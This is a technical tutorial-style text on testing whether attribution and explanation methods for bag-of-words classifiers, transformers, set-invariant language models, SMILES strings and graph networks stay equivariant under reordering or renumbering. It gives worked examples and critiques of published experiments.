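After a shuffle, the tester has to follow each copy of a repeated word through the stored index list. Matching copies by their order of appearance, so that the first "good" in the old text is paired with the first "good" in the new text, can hide these failures. For the max-pooling model, this always pairs the score of 1 with the score of 1 and produces a perfect result.

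Ties also cause trouble when software shows only the highest-scoring tokens. In "good good good film", with the original model, deletion gives each "good" a score of 1 and "film" a score of 0. Software that shows the top two tokens must leave out one "good", and it usually keeps the two with the lowest indices. After a random reordering, each copy shown before has a two-thirds chance of being shown again, so the average top-2 overlap is 0.67 even though the full attribution is exactly equivariant. Rounding can also break a tie by making one of the three equal scores slightly larger. Reporting one score for each distinct word avoids the choice, as long as the report also states how often the word occurs, because a score of 1 per copy means something different from a score of 3 for all copies.

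### The film-review experiment

Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the reordering test to a classifier trained on film reviews from IMDb. The dataset has 50,000 reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They limited the vocabulary to 1,000 words and each review to 128 tokens, and randomly split the reviews into 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. The classifier is a two-layer network that receives only the word counts. They trained it for 20 passes through the training data and kept the version with the best validation accuracy, which classified 86% of the test reviews correctly. They used 500 reviews to score the explanations.

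Crabbé and van der Schaar present the scores as a box plot for each method and do not list values for the reviews. On exactly invariant models such as the review classifier, attribution methods with an invariant baseline behave as the proofs require. Integrated Gradients and feature ablation therefore score 1 with the paper's all-zero baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe GradientSHAP and feature permutation as failing consistently across their experiments.

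Despite its name, feature permutation replaces one feature with the value that the same feature has in another randomly chosen input, rather than reordering the text. In a review, for example, it might replace the seventh token with the seventh token of another review. The stored text "good film film" corresponds to one such replacement.

Crabbé and van der Schaar do not say how many reorderings of the reviews they used to compute the scores. They report that they sampled 50 transformations for the molecules and the point clouds, and evaluated the scores exactly in all other cases because the groups were small enough. That cannot be true of the reviews, whose 128 tokens have far too many orders to enumerate. Elsewhere in the paper they say that they sample whenever a permutation group is too large, so they presumably sampled reorderings of the reviews too and left them out of the list of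 sampled cases by oversight.

The missing number of reorderings per review matters for GradientSHAP and feature permutation, but hardly matters for an exactly equivariant method, because every reordering gives a similarity of 1. If each of the 500 reviews had 50 reorderings of its own, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the probability of an error of 0.02 or more to 2 exp(−5), or about 1.3%. With one reordering per review, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

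Anyone repeating the experiment also has to decide what counts as one feature. Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a review as a table with 128 rows and 1,000 columns, one column per vocabulary word, and define an attribution as a table of the same shape, which has 128,000 scores. Ablating the entries one at a time would take 128,000 model calls per explanation, almost all of which would replace a zero with a zero. If the software treats each row as one feature, an explanation takes 128 calls plus one for the unablated text. The original review and 50 reorderings then take 51 · 129 = 6,579 calls, and 500 reviews take about 3.3 million, which is manageable for such a small network.

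In a bag-of-words model, every position adds to the same word counts, so the full gradient saliency table has the same derivatives in every row. For "not good film", each of the three rows contains −2 for "not", −1 for "good" and 0 for "film". Reordering identical rows has no effect, so a tester who compares full tables will get a score of 1 even after forgetting to reorder them. The comparison becomes meaningful if the tester uses only each row's entry for the word at that position, which gives (−2, −1, 0).

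Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the failures of GradientSHAP and feature permutation to random baselines, which need not be invariant. The low GradientSHAP scores may have another cause, because the method also computes the gradient at a random point on the path from the baseline to the input. This makes its runs differ even when the baseline is always zero.

For "not good film", a point a fraction α of the way along the path has a count of α for each word. The gradient there is −2α for "not" and 1 − 2α for "good". Drawing α = 0.1 gives scores of (−0.2, +0.8, 0), and drawing α = 0.9 gives (−1.8, −0.8, 0). Their cosine similarity is −0.17, although the text, the order and the baseline are the same. Averaging over all α gives (−1, 0, 0), which is the Integrated Gradients result. On an additive model, the gradient is the same everywhere and an all-zero baseline would remove the noise, so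 little can be inferred from a GradientSHAP score on one classifier about its score on another.

Crabbé and van der Schaar report no rerun control, so their scores could reflect sampling noise, a real dependence on position, or both. A user has reason to avoid single runs of GradientSHAP in any of these cases, but more samples would reduce only the noise.

This classifier is a weak test of the training-example and concept methods that use an internal layer. It sums the tokens before its first trained layer, so every hidden layer is invariant to token order and the choice of layer cannot affect the result.

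### Faults that reordering reveals

Position-dependent baselines, random replacement values and misaligned padding affect the scores differently. The table shows the effect of each fault on "not good film", averaged over all six orders. In the third row, the software shuffles the stored text "good film film" before every run. In the last row, the tokeniser adds one padding token before the text, but the software writes the three deletion scores into the first three of the four positions. Each word therefore receives the score of the word after it, and the last word receives 0. The comparison excludes the padding position.

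| Method | Rerun control | Equivariance score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | 1 |
| Replacement from the stored text "good film film" | 1 | 0.95 |
| Replacement from the same text, shuffled before every run | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Deletion with the scores one place out of line | 1 | 0.24 |

The stored text has a higher equivariance score than its shuffled version, but only the stored text makes the results depend on position. In the rerun control, two runs on the same input with the stored text agree perfectly, so the reordering causes all of the shortfall in its score. With the shuffled text, two runs on the same input differ just as much as two runs on different orders, and averaging many runs would remove the disagreement.

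Feature permutation on real reviews can have both problems, because it replaces each word with one chosen at random from the same position in another review.

The padding fault has the lowest score in the table and is probably the most useful one to find, because it attaches correct scores to the wrong words and the explanation can still look reasonable. For "not good film", the faulty method gives −1 to "not" and 0 to the other two words, which would not alert a reader. When the words are reordered to "good film not", it gives −2 to "film" and 0 to "good" and "not".

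### Why most deterministic methods pass

If a deterministic method is equivariant under all reorderings, a token's score can depend only on which word it is and on the word counts for the whole text. This is because, when two texts have the same word counts, some reordering turns the first into the second and moves any chosen copy of a word in the first to the place of any chosen copy of that word in the second. The two copies must therefore have the same score. Conversely, any rule that computes scores from only the word and the counts is equivariant.

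This requirement is weak because a bag-of-words model represents a text only by its words and their counts. A deterministic explanation method fails only if its software gets token positions from elsewhere, such as a stored copy of the text or a window of neighbouring tokens.

Scoring rules that ignore the model can also pass this test. If we score each word by its number of letters, "not good film" gets (3, 4, 4) and "good film not" gets (4, 4, 3), so the equivariance score is 1. Two model-based methods can both pass and still give different scores. Deletion gives "good" a score of −1 in "not good film", but Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives it 0, because the word raises the output early on the path and lowers it by the same amount later.

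## Testing models that depend on word order or are only roughly invariant

The exact tests require a model's outputs to agree up to rounding. Most language models don't meet this condition because they use word order, and a network that learned a symmetry from transformed training data meets it only roughly. For these models, a score below 1 may come from the model, the explanation method or both.

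### Why similar outputs can have different explanations

The function x₁ + x₂ is invariant to swapping its inputs. Adding a small ripple makes it only approximately invariant:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01·sin(x₁/0.0001).

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01. Its derivative is 100·cos(x₁/0.0001), so it changes the gradient's first entry by up to 100. At (1, 2), the output is 2.997 and the gradient is (−94.2, 1). At (2, 1), the output is 3.006 and the gradient is (82.3, 1), but equivariance requires the first gradient with its entries swapped, (1, −94.2). The outputs differ by 0.3%, while the cosine similarity between the required and actual gradients is about 0.

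Methods that compare outputs at distant points are much less affected. Ablation with a zero baseline gives (0.997, 2) for the first input and (2.006, 1) for the second, which is close to a swap. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores if the integral is computed exactly. But if the integral is approximated by a 50-point sum, using the point at the end of each step, x₁ gets a score of −0.43 instead of 0.997. The ripple goes through about 32 cycles between neighbouring points, so the sum misses most of it.

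With text, the outputs can match exactly on every possible input and the gradients can still disagree. Let xᵢ be 1 if position i holds the word "good" and 0 otherwise, and let

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₁²).

The last term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so word order never affects the output for a real text. But the gradient at (1, 0) is (−4, 1), so equivariance requires (1, −4) at (0, 1), and the actual gradient there is (6, 1). The proof for gradient saliency differentiates the equation f(ρx) = f(x), so the equation must also hold for the fractional inputs around each text, and checking outputs on real texts cannot establish that.

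For ablation and exact Shapley values, a tester can calculate how much disagreement to allow. Suppose the baseline is invariant and no reordering changes the output by more than ε, even when some features are blank. Each ablation score is a difference between two outputs, so it can change by at most 2ε. Shapley values average such differences, so the same limit applies. A larger change means there is an error in the software. The cosine similarity can still be low if the scores are not much larger than ε.

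### Networks that are nearly invariant

Crabbé and van der Schaar studied this problem in two experiments. The first used convolutional networks for heartbeat recordings and pictures of clothes. These networks normally end with global pooling, which combines each feature over all positions and makes the output invariant to shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the pooling with a layer that gives every position its own weights. They trained one version on randomly shifted copies of the data and another on the original data. The version trained on shifted copies became almost invariant, but the equivariance of its attributions still fell substantially.

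Crabbé and van der Schaar's second experiment used WideResNets, a type of image classifier, with an architecture that strongly favours invariance to rotations and reflections but allows training to break it. As one of these networks trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant, but the equivariance of its gradient fell sharply.

Interpolation could also account for part of the low scores. The transformations include 45° rotations, which do not map a square pixel grid onto itself. The software has to interpolate between pixels, so the proofs for permutations do not apply exactly. But the rotations were the same throughout training, so interpolation alone does not explain why the gradient's equivariance declined.

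Attributions lost more of their expected behaviour than the other kinds of explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against assuming that a model's invariance and the invariance of its explanations are linearly related. A method that scores 1 on an exactly invariant network may therefore score much lower on one whose predictions look nearly the same.

### Which transformers pass the exact test

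Transformers process text through attention layers, which compute each token's new state as a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. In a transformer encoder, every token can attend to every other token. An encoder that has no information about positions and averages the final token states is exactly invariant to token order.

To see why, let X be a table with one row per token. An attention layer computes

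Z = XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ/√d,

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is a fixed scale. It converts each row of Z into weights that add up to 1, which gives a table A, and returns AXW_V, where W_V is another learned matrix. Reordering the tokens replaces X with PX, where P is a permutation matrix. The scores become PZPᵀ, so the weights become PAPᵀ. The new result is

PAPᵀPXW_V = PAXW_V,

because PᵀP is the identity. The rows are the same as before, in the new order. The network's other layers apply one function to every token separately, so they preserve this property, and the final average removes the order.

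*RoToR* (2025) explains that generative language models depend on word order because of their position encoding and their causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. To calculate the mask's effect in a simple case, suppose that each token attends equally to all the tokens visible to it, that the output is the average of the resulting states, and that the tokens of "dull but charming" have the values −2, 0 and +3. Without a mask, every state is the average of all three values, ⅓, and so is the output. With a mask, the states are −2, −1 and ⅓, and the output is −0.89. For "charming but dull", the masked states are 3, 1.5 and ⅓, and the output is +1.61.

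In the masked model, the first word affects all three states and the last word affects only one, so "charming" contributes +1.83 to the output when it comes first and +0.33 when it comes last. An attribution that favours the first word is therefore correct for this model.

| Design | Reorderings that leave the output unchanged |
|---|---|
| No positions or causal mask; average of final states | All |
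| The same, but with the output read from a special token that stays in front | All reorderings of the other tokens |
| Absolute position embeddings | None in general |
| Attention that depends on the distance between tokens | None in general, though moving the whole text along by the same number of places has no effect |
| Causal mask | None in general |

A tester can use the first design to check explanation software even if the model of interest depends on order. Setting every position number in a trained transformer to zero and removing the mask gives a network with the same layers and an exact symmetry. Its predictions may be poor, but they don't need to be good to find faults in the software.

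### Language models that ignore the order of a set

A model that ignores all word order can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, modify language models so that they ignore only the order of items in a set, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. They first remove the position encoding and the causal mask from the prompt, which produces a bag-of-words model. They then restore the order within each item.

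The first step changes the position numbers so that no option comes before another. If the options start at position 6, the numbering restarts at 6 for each option. The text after the options keeps its usual position numbers.

These position numbers alone do not identify which tokens belong to the same item. If a prompt contains the facts "Paris is great" and "London is awful", exchanging "great" and "awful" leaves every token's position number unchanged, so the network would have no way to match each judgement to its city. The second step therefore prevents tokens in one item from attending to tokens in another item of the same set.

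Egressy and Stühmer proved that reordering the items only reorders the token states inside the network, so the output stays the same. They adapted five Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four multiple-choice datasets. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so they had to run the models at higher numerical precision to guarantee invariance in practice.

A model whose output doesn't depend on the order of the answer options can be tested for exact equivariance. The group contains all orders of the options. A question with four options has 24, so the tester can try every one. When an option moves, the scores of all its tokens must move with it. If "Budapest" is two tokens and "Paris" is one, swapping the two options moves three tokens in a cycle. Because this cycle differs from its inverse, the test also reveals whether the code applies its index list backwards.

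The option labels also need checking. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from one dataset because it gives the options an order. If the letter A always labels the first option, reordering the options changes their labels, so the model receives a different set of items.

An explanation method that scores perfectly on an adapted model may not do so on the original. The adaptation changes which tokens can attend to each other and requires further training, so the two models may compute their answers differently. A tester can also build an exactly invariant model without training by running the original on all k! orders of k options and averaging the logits for each option's content. The tester then has to explain the average itself, and four options require 24 runs for every model call.

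### Reordering blocks in an ordinary language model

Shuffling every word of a prompt usually destroys its meaning, but reordering whole blocks, such as retrieved documents or answer options, keeps each block readable. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines position bias through permutations of such blocks, keeping the question separate. Ideally, average performance would be about the same in every order.

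A tester of explanations has to compare the model's outputs question by question, because average performance can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model answers the first 70 of 100 questions correctly with the input in one order and the last 70 correctly with it in another, its accuracy is 70% both times, but 60 of its answers change between right and wrong.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small language models, reports that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when they reordered the answer options. It also describes a test by Tamba, who tried every answer order on four commercial models and detected position bias only where accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, a model answers almost everything correctly in any order, so a change in its confidence can show up in the log-probability of the answer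 but not in accuracy.

Giving a model identical options tests directly whether its output depends on their position. *Maya a1* (2026) quotes a comment in the code of Laya, a model that chooses between options without generating text, which says that the logits of five identical options spread by 3.59. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest logits, the option in the highest-scoring position gets about 36 times the probability of the one in the lowest-scoring position. Only position can explain the difference, so a faithful explanation of this model should show the effect of position.

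One usable test keeps only the reorderings that leave the model's output within a tolerance. For example, the tester might accept a change of up to 0.05 in the answer's log-probability, which is a relative change of about 5% in its probability. The report should state what share of reorderings passed, because the accepted ones may be unusual. The accepted reorderings also don't form a group, since applying one after another can push the output outside the tolerance.

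Even when reordering the words leaves the output unchanged, the correct scores may not move with their words. Suppose "charming" and "touching" both have a weight of +3 in the earlier review model, which doubles the weight of the last word. The output is 9 for both "charming but touching" and "touching but charming", and the correct attribution is (3, 0, 6) each time. The equivariance test compares the second attribution with (6, 0, 3), so a correct method gets a cosine similarity of only 0.8.

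The tester learns more by keeping all the reorderings and plotting the change in the explanation against the change in the output. Suppose one method's similarity is 0.98 when the output barely changes and falls to 0.70 as the output changes more. We would expect this pattern if the model's use of order caused most of the difference. Suppose another method's similarity is 0.75 at every point on the plot. If the rerun control rules out random sampling as the cause, the tester should check for steep gradients like those of the ripple function as well as for faults in the method.

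### Keep the generated answer fixed

A generative model adds a further complication, because reordering the prompt may change the text it writes. If the first prompt produces "Paris is the capital" and the reordered prompt produces "The capital is Paris", the two explanations concern different outputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, recommends keeping the original answer and calculating how probable it is under the changed prompt. For a prompt x and an answer y with T tokens, the quantity to explain is

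log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The tester feeds the original answer to the model one token at a time, so each prediction follows the same earlier tokens in both runs. The tester needs to check each token's log-probability as well as the total, because reordering could raise one by 0.5 and lower another by 0.5, leaving the total unchanged.

The tester also has to decide which tokens may receive scores. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions and let both the prompt and the answer so far receive scores. On average, the answer so far received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen then held the answer so far fixed and scored only the prompt. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompt scores was 0.63, and on average they shared 56% of their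 top five tokens.

Explanations also depend on which output is explained. Explanations of a token's logit and of its log-probability had a rank correlation of only 0.57. A comparison between two prompt orders must therefore use the same quantity and the same eligible tokens in both runs, because a change in either could account for the whole difference.

Nguyen's model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can jump as Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, and the gradient doesn't capture those jumps. The scores should add up to the change in output, but the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding this choice constant reduced the error to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Testers should check that the scores add up in both runs before attributing a changed explanation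 to word order.

### Do attributions favour certain positions?

A tester can check for position bias across many inputs, rather than comparing explanations one pair at a time. If the words are in random order, no position holds more informative words than another on average. If a method still often gives its highest score to the first position, the bias comes from the model, the method or both.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* with two transformer encoders, BERT and the newer ModernBERT. They created three artificial datasets of 20-token texts with random labels. One mixed the word "table", the word "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third arranged different punctuation marks in random order. Each dataset had 8,000 texts for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The models could not learn anything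 useful from random labels, so they performed at chance level.

Kamp and colleagues trained each model with 10 random seeds and applied six attribution methods. They recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each text and compared the distribution of these positions with a uniform one. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 when the distributions are equal. With base-2 logarithms, a method that always gave the first of the 20 tokens the highest score would have a distance of 0.92.

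| Method | BERT: words / commas / punctuation | ModernBERT: words / commas / punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.26 / 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.39 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.66 / 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.04 |
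| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.17 / 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.11 / 0.34 / 0.09 |

Gradient saliency had the strongest position preference in five of the six columns. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the text. With BERT, most position preferences were towards the end. ModernBERT had the weaker position preference in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but BERT had the weaker preference for particular words or punctuation marks in 15 of the 18.

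Kamp and colleagues also used real sentences, some of which described causes and effects. They combined sentences in groups of three and included all six orders of each group, for a total of 5,400 training texts and 600 test texts. In each text, either all three sentences were causal or none were. Both models learned to distinguish the two kinds with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. Across the six orders, each sentence appears twice in each position, so if the highest-scoring token were always in the same sentence, the expected distribution over positions would again be uniform.

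The departures were smaller on this task. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal content. For ModernBERT, the distances were only 0.01 to 0.03 on texts without causal content, but on causal texts they ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP.

A method's choices can be uniformly distributed even if the method is not equivariant. Suppose a method always chooses the first sentence for a third of the groups, the second for another third and the last for the rest. Its choices are uniform overall, but it ignores the content of every group. Comparing the six explanations within each group would reveal the failure.

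Kamp and colleagues attribute the position preferences to the explanation methods, because nothing in the data favors a position. The random-label experiment doesn't establish this. Chance-level accuracy shows that a model's predictions match the labels no more often than chance, but the predictions may still depend heavily on the first token. The methods disagree about the same model, so the choice of method matters. But because the methods measure different things, disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

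Kamp and colleagues also measured how the probability of the correct label changed when they removed the highest-scoring token or kept only that token. The average change was close to 0 for every method. With random labels, this would happen however much the token mattered. If removing a token shifts the model's probability by 0.3, the change is +0.3 when one label is correct and −0.3 when the other is, so the changes cancel out over many texts. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this cancellation. A tester could also replace the token at each position in turn, record the average absolute change in output, and compare these averages with the positions that each method tends to score highly.

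### Repeated, paraphrased and reordered prompts

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations change when a prompt changes but the answer does not. They divided prompts into units such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question. They then duplicated, paraphrased, or reordered and overlapped these units, using questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They scored an explanation only if the model's chosen answer or most probable next token stayed the same. This rule is looser than requiring the output probability to stay within a set tolerance.

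They compared attention weights, a perturbation method that removes one unit at a time, and their own method, RISE. RISE is meant to score each unit by the information it provides about the output that the other units do not. The main results on SQuAD were:

| Method | Rank correlation between explanations | Top-5 overlap | Credit split across duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
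| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Sengupta and colleagues claim that RISE handles duplicates better than the other methods, but attention has the lower value in these results. In a separate breakdown, RISE has rank correlations of 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrasing and 0.72 for reordering, which are hard to reconcile with the 0.31 in the main results. The breakdown covers only RISE, so it can't show which method is most sensitive to order. In another test, on 30 examples with the language model GPT-2, RISE and the perturbation method have the same averages and standard deviations on both measures, so that test provides no evidence that RISE is better.

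The theory also has a problem with duplicates. If a prompt contains one decisive instruction, RISE gives it all the credit. If the prompt repeats the instruction, both copies score 0 because neither adds anything to the other. Sengupta and colleagues prove this result, but they also state that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, which contradicts it in this case. Deletion had the same problem in the max-pooling model, where removing either copy of "good" had no effect.

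The study illustrates why a change in an explanation is hard to judge. In one example, the perturbation method gave the question 92% of the credit and RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues regard the first result as a failure, because removing a question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. But the model's answer does depend on the question. If a user wants to know which passage supported the answer, the tester can keep the question fixed and score only the passages.

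### Replacing words with similar words

Replacing one word is easier to test than a full paraphrase because most of the text stays in place. If the tokeniser splits the new word into more pieces than the old one, the tester can add up the scores of the pieces. For a longer paraphrase, the tester can add up the scores within matching phrases or sentences, leave out unmatched parts, and report their share of the total score.

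Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, searched for word substitutions that change an attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They found the words whose removal most affected the attribution, used a small language model to generate 15 replacements for each, and kept the replacements that increased the change. They then divided the change in the attribution by the change in the text's meaning, so a large ratio means that a small change in meaning greatly changed the attribution. They tested gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and attention on six kinds of classifier and five datasets.

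In one example, replacing "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key" lowered the predicted class's probability only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the attributions before and after the substitution were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The search looks for the worst case, however, so its results give little information about how an average substitution affects an explanation.

The predicted class can also stay the same when the output changes a lot. In an example about computer chips, the probability of the technology class rose from 0.78 to 0.95. This raised the odds from about 3.5:1 to 19:1, which is a good reason for some explanation scores to change.

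The new words may also provide different evidence. Ivankay and colleagues changed a headline from "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The model put both versions in the sports category, but the correlation between the attributions was only 0.02. "Playoffs" and "steelers" point to sport much more directly than "week" and "streak", so a faithful explanation could well give them more credit and the rest of the text less. The tester can check by deleting the same unchanged word from both versions. If the deletion has the same effect on both outputs but the word's score differs, the explanation needs a closer look.

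### Molecules written as text

The paraphrase test is cleaner in chemistry. SMILES notation writes a molecule as a string of characters, and a molecule usually has several valid strings. Formaldoxime, for example, can be written as C=NO, ON=C or N(=C)O. All three describe the same atoms and bonds, so replacing one with another is certain to preserve the meaning.

The atoms in the strings also correspond one to one. Suppose an attribution for C=NO gives the carbon 1, the double bond 4, the nitrogen 2 and the oxygen 3. For ON=C, the expected scores in string order are 3, 2, 4 and 1. In N(=C)O, the two brackets have no counterpart in the original string, so the tester should compare only the atoms and bonds, and separately report the share of the score that went to brackets and other notation. A large share would show that the explanation depends on how the molecule is written.

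A language model that reads SMILES strings is not automatically invariant to the choice of string, so the tester first has to compare its outputs for different strings of the same molecule. One way to get exact invariance is to convert every string to a single standard form before it reaches the model. If the software explains the standard string and maps the scores back to the atoms, those scores can't depend on which string the user entered, except where the molecule contains interchangeable atoms. But a test that includes the conversion covers only the complete system. The model itself may still give different outputs for two strings of the same molecule, and the conversion hides this from the user.

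## Testing a graph model by renumbering nodes

A graph network receives a molecule as a list of numbered atoms and the bonds between them. The numbering is as arbitrary as the choice of SMILES string, so a tester can change it and check whether the explanation is renumbered in the same way. If the network uses message passing and an order-free pooling step, its output is exactly invariant to renumbering, and an equivariant explanation method should score 1.

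For each graph, the tester repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random permutation g of the node numbers.
2. Apply g to the whole graph object: the node features, both endpoints of every edge, the target node if there is one, and any other array with one entry per node.
3. Explain the model's output on the renumbered graph.
4. Undo the permutation. The score of node i is now at position g(i), and the score of edge i–j is at the pair g(i)–g(j).
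5. Compare the result with the explanation of the original graph.

Undoing the permutation on the new explanation gives the same similarity as applying it to the old one. It also puts every explanation of a molecule into the original numbering, so the tester can compare them directly.

How g changes the edge data depends on how the software stores them. An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, and g reorders the rows and columns. In an edge list, g changes only the endpoints' numbers, so an attribute such as the bond type stays in the same row.

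### A path of four nodes

Suppose four nodes form the path 1–2–3–4 and have the values 1, 2, 3 and 1. The model multiplies the values at the two ends of each edge and adds the products, so its output is 2 + 6 + 3 = 11. One message-passing layer can do this if each node multiplies its value by the sum of its neighbours' values, and the pooling step adds the results and halves the total.

Deleting an edge removes its product, so the edge scores are 2, 6 and 3. Setting a node's value to zero removes the products of all its edges, so the node scores are (2, 8, 9, 3).

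Now let g add 1 to node numbers 1 to 3 and turn 4 into 1. The values become (1, 1, 2, 3), the edges become 2–3, 3–4 and 1–4, and the output is still 11. The node scores on the renumbered graph are (3, 2, 8, 9). The old nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 are now at positions 2, 3, 4 and 1, and reading the scores in that order gives (2, 8, 9, 3) again.

| Edge in the original graph | Same edge after renumbering | Score |
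|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 2–3 | 3–4 | 6 |
| 3–4 | 1–4 | 3 |

The label 2–3 occurs in both graphs but refers to different edges. Positions in the edge list are also unreliable, because some libraries sort the list. After renumbering, the sorted list is 1–4, 2–3, 3–4, with scores (3, 2, 6). If the tester compares these scores position by position with the original (2, 6, 3), the cosine similarity is 36/49 ≈ 0.73, although the method is exactly equivariant. The tester should look up each original edge by its renumbered endpoints.

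A subgraph explanation is a set of nodes or edges. If the software shows the two highest-scoring edges, it shows 2–3 and 3–4 for the original graph, and 3–4 and 1–4 for the renumbered one. Undoing the permutation turns the second set into the first.

Jaccard similarity is a suitable measure for sets. It is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Unlike the share of matching entries, it ignores edges that neither explanation selected. If two explanations of a 30-edge molecule select three edges each and have none in common, 80% of the entries match, but the Jaccard similarity is 0.

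### Explaining the prediction for one node

Some graph models make a separate prediction for each node, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network. For these models, the tester has to apply the renumbering to the target node too. Suppose a version of the path model outputs each node's value times the sum of its neighbours' values. For node 2, the output is 2 · (1 + 3) = 8, and the explanation of that output gives the node scores (2, 8, 6, 0). The renumbering turns node 2 into node 3, so the tester then has to explain the output for node 3, which is also 8.

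If the tester leaves the target at 2 after renumbering, the software explains the node that used to be number 1. That node's output is 2, and its explanation scores are (2, 2, 0, 0) in the original numbering. These scores have a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the correct explanation, and the tester could mistake the difference for a fault in the method. The tester can catch the error by comparing the target's output before and after renumbering.

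To save time, some software extracts the target's neighbourhood before explaining the target, and renumbers the extracted nodes. The tester then has to undo both this renumbering and the test's own. The comparison should also cover only nodes that can affect the target. A network with three message-passing layers carries information at most three steps, so ablation gives every node farther away a score of 0. In a large graph, these zeros would raise the rank correlation in the same way as padding.

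### The Mutagenicity experiment

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran the renumbering test on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause genetic mutations. According to Xu and colleagues, it contains 4,337 molecules with an average of about 30 atoms each. Thirty atoms can be numbered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, so Crabbé and van der Schaar sampled 50 permutations for each of their 433 test molecules.

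The network has five message-passing layers, each of which gives every atom a state of 32 numbers. It adds up the final states and passes the total through two more layers. The input identifies each atom as one of 14 elements, and the network does not use bond attributes.

They tested SimplEx and concept activation regions. SimplEx approximates the internal state of the test molecule by a weighted mixture of the states of training molecules, and uses the weights as scores. Concept activation regions are like concept activation vectors but allow a curved boundary between inputs with and without the concept. They trained the concept classifiers, each on 500 molecules, to detect four chemical patterns associated with mutagenicity, including two linked nitrogen atoms and the presence of chlorine, bromine or iodine.

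Crabbé and van der Schaar again give only box plots. However, when they checked whether 50 permutations were enough, they excluded all methods with scores of about 1, which left only GradientSHAP for Mutagenicity.

| Explanation | Scores of about 1 | Lower scores | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, feature ablation | GradientSHAP | Feature permutation, occlusion |
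| Influential training examples | Influence functions, TracIn, and SimplEx and representation similarity on an invariant layer | None | SimplEx and representation similarity on an equivariant layer |
| Concept classifiers | Activation vectors and activation regions on an invariant layer | None | Both methods on an equivariant layer |

Feature permutation and the methods that read an equivariant layer were not tested because they need all inputs to have the same size, and molecules differ in their number of atoms. Occlusion was not tested because it was specific to convolutional networks.

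Without these omissions, the results might have looked worse. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested three-dimensional objects, each made of 1,000 points, on a network that ignores how the points are numbered. Feature permutation scored below 1 in this test, and so did SimplEx and both kinds of concept classifier when they were applied to an equivariant layer.

As with the film reviews, the lack of a rerun control leaves open whether GradientSHAP's low score reflects random sampling or the numbering.

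The network doesn't use bond attributes, so the feature methods had only atom features to score, and the experiment doesn't test edge scores. It also leaves out GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for graphs.

### GNNExplainer and its random start

GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction, and there can be more than one such set. Suppose a molecule has two bonds, either of which is enough, and the method gives them weights a and b between 0 and 1. A simple loss for it to minimise is

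(1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.3(a + b).

The first term is large when the method removes both bonds, and the second penalises keeping them. The loss is 1 if both weights are 0 and 0.6 if both are 1. Its minimum is 0.3, when one weight is 1 and the other is 0.

Gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − b) − 0.3 and b at the rate (1 − a) − 0.3. The difference a − b therefore grows at a rate equal to its current size, and the method selects the bond that starts with the larger weight. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), it ends at (1, 0), and starting from (0.4, 0.6), it ends at (0, 1). Each result correctly identifies a bond that is enough for the prediction, but the cosine similarity between the two results is 0.

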